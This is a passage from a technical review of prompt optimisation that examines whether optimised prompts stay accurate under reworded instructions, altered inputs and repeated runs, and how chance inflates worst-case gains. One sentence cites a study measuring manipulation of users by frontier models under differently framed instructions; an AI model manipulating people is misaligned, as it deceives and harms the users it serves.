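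Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% with InstructZero to 75.6%, with 18 wins, eight ties and six losses. Translation improved by about 11 points, while object counting fell from 48% to 38%. The abstract reports much larger gains, which conflict with the task-by-task results. For rewriting informal text, the abstract gives a rise from 61.3% to between 85 and 90%, but the task-by-task results show a rise from 63% to 68%. For debugging, the abstract gives a gain of about 25 points and the task-by-task results give 10. Li attributes the larger gains to shifted test data but doesn't explain how the data were shifted, so the 32-task average is more trustworthy.

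### PGO: altering the inputs on purpose

Inputs can also get worse without their subject changing. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PertBench, a benchmark that alters input text in nine ways. Some add noise, such as typing errors or stray characters. Others swap in synonyms, paraphrase a sentence or change its syntax. The paraphrasing changes the review or article the model has to process and leaves the instruction the same.

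Their optimiser, PGO (Pseudo Gradient Optimization), runs five rounds of these steps:

1. Have GPT-3.5 alter some training inputs so that the task model does badly on them, while keeping their meaning.
2. Ask it to compare the altered inputs with the originals and summarise the differences. This summary is the "pseudo-gradient".
3. Show the optimiser model the current prompt and the summary, and ask for a prompt that copes better with such changes. Paraphrase the result to get more candidates.
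4. Keep the candidate with the best total score across the kinds of alteration.

A textual gradient in ProTeGi describes what is wrong with the prompt, whereas one in PGO describes how the inputs have changed. PGO maximises average performance across these changes, so it can select a prompt that does badly on one of them.

PGO's prompts beat hand-written ones in all 12 comparisons using GPT-3.5 on altered inputs from six classification datasets. Their scores average 74.3%, against 72.9% for the hand-written prompts. The paper gives PGO's average as 73.2%, which doesn't match its own figures. The gains were larger in summarisation, where ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, rose from 12.6 to 16.7 on noisy articles.

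Doing better on altered inputs is not the same as being more robust to alteration. Shi and colleagues also tested both kinds of prompt on clean inputs with GPT-4o-mini:

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt, clean → altered | PGO prompt, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 86.3% → 83.0% | 86.8% → 83.5% |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 41.5% → 41.6% | 44.5% → 42.5% |
| TREC (question types) | 63.3% → 59.2% | 65.3% → 61.1% |

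PGO's prompts lost at least as much accuracy as the hand-written ones on all three datasets. They were better prompts overall, but there is no evidence in these figures that they resist noise better.

### Promptor: the same prompt, run again

Even if the prompt and the input both stay the same, the output can vary. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, use "stability" for consistency across such repeats. They run one prompt N times, convert each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the similarity of every pair:

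S(p) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

If three outputs have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the stability score is 0.85.

The Promptor system splits a large job into subtasks and writes a prompt for each. When a prompt's stability falls below a threshold, a reviewer model looks for the part responsible, which may be the role, the requirements, the background knowledge or the context. It rewrites that part, and the system tests the prompt again.

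Across 2,000 prompts, stability correlated at 0.73 with the success rate over six runs. This doesn't show that raising stability causes success, because an easy subtask would produce outputs that are both consistent and correct. In a more informative experiment on 50 programming tasks, removing the reviewer lowered the share of correct results from 91% to 77%. Keeping the reviewer but replacing the stability score with a comparison of word probabilities lowered it to 83%. So more than half of the reviewer's benefit may come from particular features of the stability score, and the rest from having some trigger for revision. Like a flip rate, the stability score doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

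### Why these results don't establish paraphrase stability

All four methods improve something a user might reasonably call robustness, but none of the experiments measures the effect of rewording a finished instruction.

| Method | What varies | What happens to different wordings of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | The dataset | They vote on labels, then compete |
| DRO-InstructZero | The weight of each task | They compete as candidates |
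| PGO | The text of the input | They compete as candidates |
| Promptor | The random choices in each run | A revision replaces the unstable version |

A prompt could pass every test in the table and still fail when someone rewords it. Suppose it scores 85% on Yelp and Flipkart, does just as well when reviews contain typos, and produces identical answers on every run. A colleague then changes "Answer positive or negative" to "Say how the customer feels", and the model starts answering "delighted", which the scoring program can't read.

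A clear instruction may well help with several kinds of change at once, so these methods could also make prompts more stable under paraphrase. Testing that would take little work, since the researchers already have the final prompts and test sets. Supporters of input robustness can also reply that the lack of a paraphrase test doesn't matter to a team that never rewords its prompts. These supporters still need evidence that the gains on new inputs are real.

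### How much the best of 36 prompts gains by chance

Researchers often measure robustness to different inputs by the accuracy of the group that fares worst. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the November 2026 audit whose chance levels came up in connection with ProTeGi, Marchenko and Somov examine what a gain in this figure means. They write the worst-group score of a prompt as

W(p) = min over groups g of BA_g(p)

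BA, or balanced accuracy, is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. A typical report compares many prompts with the seed p₀ and gives the largest gain:

max over i of [ W(pᵢ) − W(p₀) ]

Both the maximum and the minimum pick extreme values from noisy measurements. To find out how large a gain noise alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov use the bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by redrawing examples from the existing one:

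1. Draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, keeping the size of each group and class the same. Use it for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's worst-group gain over the seed on this set.
3. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the original test set. What remains varies around roughly zero, as if no prompt were better than the seed.
4. Record the largest of these remainders.
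5. Repeat 4,000 times. The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline.

Using the same redrawn examples for every prompt matters because similar prompts tend to be lucky together, which lowers the baseline.

The main task model was Gemma 3 12B. The prompts came from optimisers including APE, ProTeGi, GPO, EvoPrompt and GEPA, plus 11 versions of the seed that changed only how strict it was in doubtful cases. The gains are in percentage points:

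| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain observed | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile by chance | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Probability of doing as well by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

Of the groups in CivilComments, the seed prompt did worst on comments mentioning white people. The best gain in the worst-group score was smaller than chance would produce on average. On average, GPO's three prompts scored 1.2 points below the seed on this measure and the three from standard ProTeGi scored 2.6 points below it, though none of these differences was significant.

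Many of the prompts shifted the balance between missing toxic comments and flagging harmless ones, but none significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test set, and five lowered it. The audit shows that the reported gain is not evidence of improvement, but it could have missed a small real gain, because the 95% intervals for worst-group gains extended about 2.5 points either way.

### When the minimum hides an improvement

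In the multilingual test, Amharic was the worst language under the seed prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A prompt from GEPA raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the worst language, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant.

GEPA's prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, while the best of the strictness edits caught 76% with about the same rate of false alarms, so the improvement did not come only from flagging more comments. Reporting the gain for the group that started out worst, alongside the change in the minimum, would reveal cases like this.

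The number of groups also affects how many gains are significant. On the full MultiNLI test set, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the seed. Marchenko and Somov then split the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the worst one. The predictions had not changed, but each group contained only a tenth of the data, so the typical number of significant gains fell to zero.

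The rule for choosing the final prompt also had a large effect. A simulation on MultiNLI covered 72 ways of choosing a prompt from the finished pool. Without a length penalty, the chosen prompt was significantly better than the seed in 75% of draws on average. With a small penalty for prompts over 300 words, it was never significantly better. The best prompt was 554 words long, and the penalty lowered its score by more than the entire spread in quality between the prompts.

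### Gains that disappear on another model

Four optimised prompts significantly helped the group that had started out worst on Gemma. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two other models that were about as accurate under the seed prompt. These are the gains in points for that group:

| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic (run 43) | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
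| GEPA, Amharic (run 42) | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, MultiNLI *verbatim* genre | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, MultiNLI *verbatim* genre | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains on Gemma carried over to other models. Three of the MultiNLI results were significant losses, and all eight differences from Gemma were significant. Luck in choosing the prompts could explain gains shrinking towards zero, but it would not normally produce significant losses, so the prompts seem to have corrected errors particular to Gemma.

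Four prompts on two benchmarks are a small sample, and other studies have had mixed results. *APO-DD* (2026) describes an optimiser for separating the interleaved conversations in a group chat. When the researchers moved its output from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B, the systems with optimised task instructions beat the seed in all but one setting, where they tied. Systems with an optimised way of presenting the chat mostly scored below the seed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more accurate with one prompt borrowed from another model than with any prompt optimised for it directly. A team can't assume that a prompt will or won't transfer, but it can check for little money, as the audit's test on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

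### A chance baseline for the worst paraphrase

The same statistical problem affects any objective that uses the worst of several scores, including TARE's worst-paraphrase objective. If ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each is tested on 150 questions with independent errors, the lowest score will average about 80.5%, so the prompt will appear to have a weak paraphrase when it has none.

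Choosing among candidates adds an error in the other direction. Suppose the seed and 20 candidates are all equally good, and each gets the score of its worst paraphrase out of three. The seed's score would average 82.5%, while the highest-scoring candidate's would typically be about 86.3%. Noise alone would produce an apparent gain of nearly four points in worst-case accuracy. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, as in the earlier estimate for ProTeGi, the false gain would fall to about two points.

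The size of the error depends on how clearly one case stands out as the worst. On MultiNLI, the same genre remained the worst in about 91% of the redrawn test sets, and noise lowered the minimum by only 0.1 points. On CivilComments, the worst group stayed the same in only 47% of them, and noise lowered the minimum by 1.3 points. Paraphrases of a stable prompt should resemble CivilComments, because their true accuracies are close together and any of them might score lowest.

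The audit's baseline could be used here with one change. For each redrawn set of questions, a researcher would find every candidate's worst paraphrase again, compute its gain over the seed's worst paraphrase, and continue as before. Another remedy is to choose a prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other. Marchenko and Somov did this to check whether optimisers had discarded better prompts than the ones they returned. On the full data, the best discarded prompt looked 2.1 points better on average than the returned one. When they picked it on one half and scored it on the other, the advantage disappeared.

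Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, turn repeated splitting into a general procedure called SIREN. After a search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a fresh set of questions. In each split, one part of the questions determines each prompt's weight and the other measures the weighted result. The weights in the main experiments are so even that a prompt scoring 85% gets a weight of only 52.5% against one scoring 75%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which may differ from the performance of the one prompt a team deploys.

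These corrections deal with noise in the questions, but they don't reveal bad wordings that nobody tested. A benchmark has a fixed list of languages or genres, whereas TARE's three paraphrases cover only a few of the many possible rewordings.

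## How much wording still matters, and whether to fix the model instead

If current models gave nearly the same answers however a prompt was worded, leaving paraphrases out of an optimiser's objective would do little harm. Early studies suggested that wording mattered a great deal, but more recent work attributes much of that effect to how researchers scored the answers.

Some of these experiments reword the instruction, which is the part a prompt optimiser writes, and others reword the question that follows it, as different users might. Only the first kind directly tests the effect of editing an optimised prompt.

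### The early evidence for large effects

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, searched for changes to an instruction that would damage a model's performance. Their programs introduced typing errors, swapped words for near-synonyms, or added irrelevant text such as "and true is true". They also wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English, to imitate the phrasing of people from different countries. These methods produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets.

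On average, the changes reduced performance relative to the original score by 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. A prompt that had scored 80% would fall to about 25% on Vicuna but only to about 74% on GPT-4. The 8% figure may be too low, because Zhu and colleagues found it too expensive to attack GPT-4 directly and instead reused the prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT.

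Most of these changes are harsher than an ordinary paraphrase. The translated instructions come closest to one, and they lowered performance by 22% on average across the models. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop across all the attacks from about 33% to 21%. This somewhat supports the idea that MIPRO's demonstrations make its prompts less fragile.

Other researchers studied prompt changes that were not designed to do harm. *Same Question, Different Words* cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing the field names and separators in a prompt's examples could drastically alter performance. Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between versions of an instruction, and called for benchmarks to test models with many wordings. *ProSA* (2024) extended such tests to open-ended answers, though the cost of the OpenAI models limited it to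 three versions of each prompt on two chat benchmarks.

Ordinary paraphrases often had small effects even then. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) applied 26 kinds of paraphrase to the instructions for 120 tasks and ran five open models on 200 examples per task. The median gain was 1.16% and the median loss 0.87%.

Their much larger figures come from choosing the best wording after the prompts have been scored, which could improve Llama 3 8B by 21.1%. Part of that gain would be luck. If 26 prompts all had a true accuracy of 58% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about seven points above that on 200 examples. Some of the rewrites also add information. One replaces "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. This gives the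 model the permitted answers, so any improvement is not purely an effect of wording.

### Correct answers scored as errors

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. They scored the answers by the usual automatic rules, then again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same thing as the reference answer.

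One of the usual scoring rules compares the words in the model's answer with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one word matches and the answer gets half marks. A paraphrase of the prompt that makes the model spell out numbers would therefore seem to lower its accuracy.

Log-likelihood scoring, the usual method for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without using the reply it would write. Under one of the 12 templates, the model is supposed to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability that it would begin with "A" or "B" may reveal little about its choice.

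On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. Using the judge instead reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to half a point, with an average score of 90%. For the older Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the artefact is not confined to recent models.

The rankings of the models also became more consistent. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates:

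| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no usual rule | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH the judge made no difference, because the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. Changing the judge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-4o-mini also made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' ranking still varied a good deal under the judge. Hua and colleagues report a higher correlation of 0.90 on this set, but that figure includes three commercial models that the usual scoring could not cover.

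Log-likelihood scoring is still a problem for larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewords the answer options instead of the prompt and scores each option by its best wording. Scoring this way reduced the differences between a model's scores in different languages, including for open models of up to 120 billion parameters.

The average was stable, but by the students' grades, 27% of questions across all six benchmarks were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Hua and colleagues regard this as minimal variation, but it could matter to someone who relies on individual answers. Their agreement statistic implies that, for two templates chosen at random, one answer would be right and the other wrong on between 4% and 9% of questions. Some of that variation may come from rerunning the model or from inconsistent grading, and the MATH templates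 changed the worked examples as well as the wording.

### When a parsing error is a real failure

Suppose a company uses a model to read supplier contracts. The prompt is "Give the payment period in days, as a number", and the model answers "30". A colleague changes the prompt to "State how long we have to pay", and the model answers "Thirty days". Both answers are correct, and a person could use either. But a program that schedules the payment by looking for digits would find none in the second answer, and the invoice would go unpaid.

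A scoring error in a benchmark is therefore a real failure if the deployed system reads answers in the same rigid way. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. Software around the agent matched each request to a step in a plan and could block disallowed steps. When another model reworded the requests, the agent's results got worse with this software but did not change significantly without it. The software confused "the major equipment acquisition" with a neighbouring step that also involved equipment. It still agreed with the correct label 98% of the time, so a small rate of misreading was enough to do measurable harm.

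The best remedy is often to change the parser. The company could accept numbers written as words, or use a setting that forces the model to return a number in a fixed field. Either change would cover every future wording of the prompt, whereas an optimiser such as TARE can only favour prompts whose sampled paraphrases produce answers the parser can read. If the parser can't be changed, the optimiser should score candidates with it, because a more lenient scorer would accept answers that fail for the company's users.

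### Reworded questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each. The average model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases, though their ranking hardly changed. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

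Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the answer, which resembles the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. The problem should be milder here because the instruction and option numbering stayed the same for every wording. But they generated the paraphrases with GPT-4o mini and did not check them all by hand, so some changed answers may be correct responses to a question whose meaning had changed. The original questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the paraphrases look harder than they are.

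However, four of the models have identical scores on every benchmark, all close to chance. They probably chose the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent and raise the average consistency. Lunardi and colleagues also mention that rewording the instruction, as opposed to the question, did not change the answers, but they did not test this systematically.

A check on models from 2026 found no clear effect. The prompts in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ask whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk, or to an object about to suffer damage. For example, a dog in a waterproof coat and a watercolour painting are both out in the rain. The researchers compared 262 of these questions with checked paraphrases, leaving the system's instruction, "Answer the user's question", unchanged. These are the shares of responses that put the person or animal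 first:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

The test could have missed a moderate shift, and for Jev even a large one. It also compares overall rates, so choices on individual questions could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

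Changes in content had much clearer effects. When the researchers inserted a sentence into four models' reasoning saying that living things take priority over property, the share choosing the person or animal rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Adding a rule while tidying up a prompt may therefore do more damage than only rewording it.

### Reworded instructions in newer models and agents

Recent tests of reworded instructions have mixed results, and they rarely measure accuracy on the ordinary tasks people optimise prompts for. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) examines how the framing of an instruction, from prohibitive to permissive, affects manipulation by frontier models. The researchers first decided what result would count as stable, then rewrote each framing in a formal and a conversational style. The measured effects stayed within 20% of the originals, close enough to preserve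 the conclusions. However, the figures combine several models, and individual models could have changed more.

Open-ended tasks can be more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent an alien creature and scores how original it is. Six versions of the prompt differed only in details such as "imagine" or "envision", and "creature" or "organism". GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each version got ten responses, so some of this variation is noise. However, the same wording produced the highest score for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that it encouraged stranger creatures. The task has no right or wrong answers, so these swings don't show that accuracy would vary as much.

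Wording can still strongly affect a small model's score, even when the task has a definite answer. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a study of small models as components of agents, Llama 3.2 1B's score on one task fell from 0.913 to 0.551 after a neutral rewording of the instruction.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents a set of files and considerable freedom, and found that each model behaved in the same general way under every rewording, though the details varied widely. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. Each figure comes from ten runs, which is too few for precision but enough to rule out chance for a change from none to all.

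*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent's early misreading can also affect everything that follows. If a rewording caused an agent to misread 1% of its steps, and it could never recover from a misreading, it would fail about 39% of 50-step tasks. This is an upper estimate because real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, but a one-point change in accuracy on single questions could still matter much more in a long task.

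Leaving paraphrases out of the objective probably does little harm when the model is strong, the task has definite answers and the parser is tolerant. When the judge scored the answers, most of the models Hua and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations of about one point or less across templates. A score of 90% on 300 validation questions has a standard error of 1.7 points, so differences that small would be hard for a search to detect.

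That description does not fit many uses of prompt optimisers. Companies often optimise a prompt so that they can replace an expensive model with a cheap one, which may be more sensitive to wording. In Wahle and colleagues' experiments, smaller models generally changed more. Hua and colleagues tested unoptimised templates, and a prompt tuned closely to one model could be more fragile.

### Training the model to ignore wording

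An alternative to optimising prompts is to retrain the model to be less sensitive to wording, which could protect every prompt at once. *Same Question, Different Words* proposes a method for this called Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP). The method builds on the observation that when a paraphrase of a user's request produced a poor response from Llama 2 13B, the model's internal representations of the paraphrase and the original tended to be further apart. The correlation was only 0.36, so distance is a weak guide to which paraphrases will fail.

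LAP doesn't write paraphrases. It adds a list of numbers, δ, to the model's internal representation of the request, as a substitute for rewording it. Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the model fixed and looks for the largest change that hardly affects how well the model predicts the correct response:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J(δ) is the model's loss on the correct response with the change δ, J(0) is its loss without it, and ε is the permitted difference. The limit is meant to preserve the meaning of the request, on the assumption that a true paraphrase would not make the correct response much less likely. The second step keeps δ fixed and trains the model to give the correct response despite it. LAP mixes this with ordinary training on unaltered requests.

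TARE searches for the paraphrase that does the most harm, while LAP searches for the most distant change that does little harm. Despite its name, LAP therefore does not train directly on the worst case.

The experiments used 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with GPT-4's response to the original request, and the win rate is the estimated probability that it preferred the trained model's response. The best and worst columns take the highest and lowest win rate for each request and then average over the requests:

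| Model and training | Original wording | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 15.1% | 15.4% | 47.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, added paraphrases | 11.5% | 13.8% | 39.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, consistency | 10.8% | 11.6% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAP | 12.6% | 15.5% | 49.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 7.9% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, added paraphrases | 9.7% | 12.4% | 44.3% | 1.6% |
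| Mistral 7B, consistency | 8.7% | 10.5% | 42.9% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, LAP | 11.1% | 14.1% | 41.9% | 1.6% |

LAP improved the worst case slightly over ordinary training for both models. On Llama 3 8B, however, the gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 45.8 to 47.8 points, and responses to the original wording got worse. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to paraphrases as it does to the original, had the highest worst-case score on that model. It also had the lowest average, so some of its consistency may have come from giving uniformly weaker responses.

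The gains are also small compared with other differences in the paper. A second set of results for LAP on Llama 3 8B gives a worst-case win rate of 5.0% instead of 2.0%, an unexplained difference several times the improvement over ordinary training. The clearest benefit appeared when the researchers followed LAP with further training on human preferences. LAP then raised the average win rate from 24.6% to 31.5%, but the worst case only from 4.8% to 5.1%. LAP seems to improve responses in general more than it reduces sensitivity to wording. It had little effect on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

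Unlike prompt search, retraining requires access to the model's weights, suitable training data and hardware to train on, and the team must then host the new model itself. It also has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new base model, and check that training has not damaged other abilities. In return, a retrained model costs no more to run, and it could help with user requests, whose wording the team cannot control.

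Most companies, then, depend on the model's developer to fix it. Developers already train models on instructions phrased in many ways, and newer models seem less sensitive to wording on many tasks. We don't know whether LAP would help with reworded instructions, because its experiments reworded only users' requests.

### Rewording the optimiser's own instructions

A prompt optimiser itself uses prompts, which tell the optimiser model how to revise a candidate prompt. Shi and colleagues tested whether their optimiser, GRACE, depends on the wording of these instructions. They wrote five paraphrases of each of six sections, four from the instruction for updating a prompt and two from the instruction for compressing it, and ran GRACE with each paraphrase on five difficult reasoning tasks.

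Rewording the instructions one section at a time hardly changed the results. The finished prompts averaged 94.13% accuracy with the original instructions and between 93.92% and 94.17% with the reworded versions. Shi and colleagues conclude that capable models are often insensitive to small changes in phrasing when the intention stays the same.

The optimiser model here was DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and GRACE gives it up to 80 attempts. GRACE also rejects any update that doesn't improve the validation score. A poorly worded instruction could therefore produce more bad candidates without affecting the final prompt much. Shi and colleagues reworded only one section at a time, so they did not test a complete rewrite. They also say they reran experiments that gave anomalous results. If they did that here, they may have removed some of the failures that the test was meant to find.

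The test is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt GRACE's instructions to a new project, but it doesn't measure the effect of rewording the prompts that GRACE produces. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, runs those prompts, with one attempt at each question and no validation step to discard a bad answer. Shi and colleagues themselves justify GRACE's validation step by the task model's "high prompt sensitivity". They could easily have tested the effect of rewording by paraphrasing the finished prompts and running them on the same test questions.

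## Whether more accurate prompts are also more stable

If accurate prompts also tend to be stable, an optimiser that searches only for accuracy will tend to find stable prompts too. The results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on this. In a study of 12,000 instructions, those with higher average scores varied much less when reworded. In a study of medical records, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates (the share of answers that change when the prompt is paraphrased).

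### 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions from a public collection of requests for work such as code, stories and calculations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one ten times, using each of five methods twice: restructuring the sentences, adding irrelevant background, changing the style, making the request vaguer, and adding typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

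For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. The line that best fits the results is

mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The fitted line predicts a mean score of about 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5, and about 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. Its R² is 0.70, so it accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that better prompts are more robust.

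But the comparison is between different tasks. The model answers an easy request well however someone words it, which gives a high mean and a small spread, while for a hard request some wordings succeed and others fail. An optimiser chooses between wordings of a single task, and this result doesn't show that the more accurate of two such wordings is also the more stable.

Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, because the same failures lower the mean and increase the spread. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 95 and one scores 40. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is about 16. If a second version also drops to 40, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 21. The cap of 100 adds to this effect, because an instruction that averages 98 can't have a standard deviation above about 14, while one that averages 75 could reach 43.

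The relationship may also be weak for most of the instructions. Xie and colleagues count 3,247 instructions, or 27%, with a mean score above the median and a spread below the median. That share would be 25% if the two measures were unrelated and about 41% if they followed a normal distribution with this R². The most likely explanation is that a minority of instructions with very low scores and large spreads produce most of the correlation.

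The scoring method could also exaggerate the variation among answers of nearly equal quality, because Grok scored all 11 answers together, with instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores for even slight differences. Some of the variation also comes from vagueness and irrelevant background, which go beyond paraphrasing.

Finally, the mean covers all 11 versions, whereas an accuracy-only search scores each candidate under one wording. The study therefore supports maximising average accuracy over paraphrases more than it supports ignoring them.

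### Making requests more specific

Xie and colleagues also built an agent that rewrites requests to make them more stable. It replaces general words with technical terms and adds explicit directions about the method or format. They tested it on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. These are the judge's scores:

| Task | Mean, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
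| Code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |

The abstract reports a 40.7% reduction in "performance variance" for code. That figure refers to the standard deviation of ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference text), which fell from 3.24 to 1.92. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, fell by about 65%.

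Spread fell on all six tasks, while the mean rose on four and fell on two, creative writing and health. Greater stability can therefore come with either higher or lower quality. Xie and colleagues suggest that the added constraints prevented some of the best answers as well as the worst.

Part of the gain in stability comes from asking for something more specific. In one example, "Write a python function to sort a list" becomes a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with rules about empty lists, speed and the form of the result. The original request led to several sorting methods, any of which might have been acceptable, so someone who only wanted a sorted list gains little from getting QuickSort every time.

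*Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (2025) also found that stability can improve without a loss of accuracy. It tested a method that presents a prompt's worked examples in several formats. Compared with ordinary prompts, the method generally reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten formats, by 46% in one case, and raised both the lowest and highest accuracies. Ordinary prompts did better in three combinations of task and model.

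### Similar accuracy, different flip rates

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared prompts for the same task, which is closer to the choice an optimiser makes. They used three tasks based on medical records. The first, MedAlign applicability, is to decide whether a patient's chart supports a clinician's request. The second, MedAlign correctness, is to decide whether clinicians judged a model's response correct. The third is to identify which of six multiple sclerosis (MS) labels, including "not documented", a neurology note supports.

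Kolbeinsson and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B several prompts with the same meaning on the MedAlign applicability task and measured each prompt's average flip rate over three paraphrases. Prompts with similar accuracy had widely different flip rates, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable. They report similar patterns on other tasks and models.

Some of these differences may be noise. If three paraphrases change 3%, 4% and 38% of the answers, the average is 15%, but a different sample of three might not have included the one that changed 38%. Still, the result is evidence that an accurate prompt isn't necessarily stable.

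Larger models tended to be both more accurate and more stable. Switching to a better model may therefore improve both accuracy and stability, even if finding a more accurate prompt for the same model doesn't improve stability.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested whether they could detect instability from the model's confidence, without running paraphrases. For MedGemma 4B, they measured the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers. Larger gaps went with greater stability, but the correlation was only 0.204 (p = 0.056), so confidence is a poor substitute for testing paraphrases.

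### Searching for accuracy and stability together

Their optimiser works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on the labelled examples and measure its accuracy.
2. Have a language model write three paraphrases of the prompt. Run them and measure the flip rate.
3. Collect the examples that the model got wrong and those whose answers changed.
4. Show these to the optimiser model, along with the prompt and its scores, and ask for new candidates.
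5. Score each candidate on accuracy and stability, with equal weights. Adopt the best one if it beats the current prompt.
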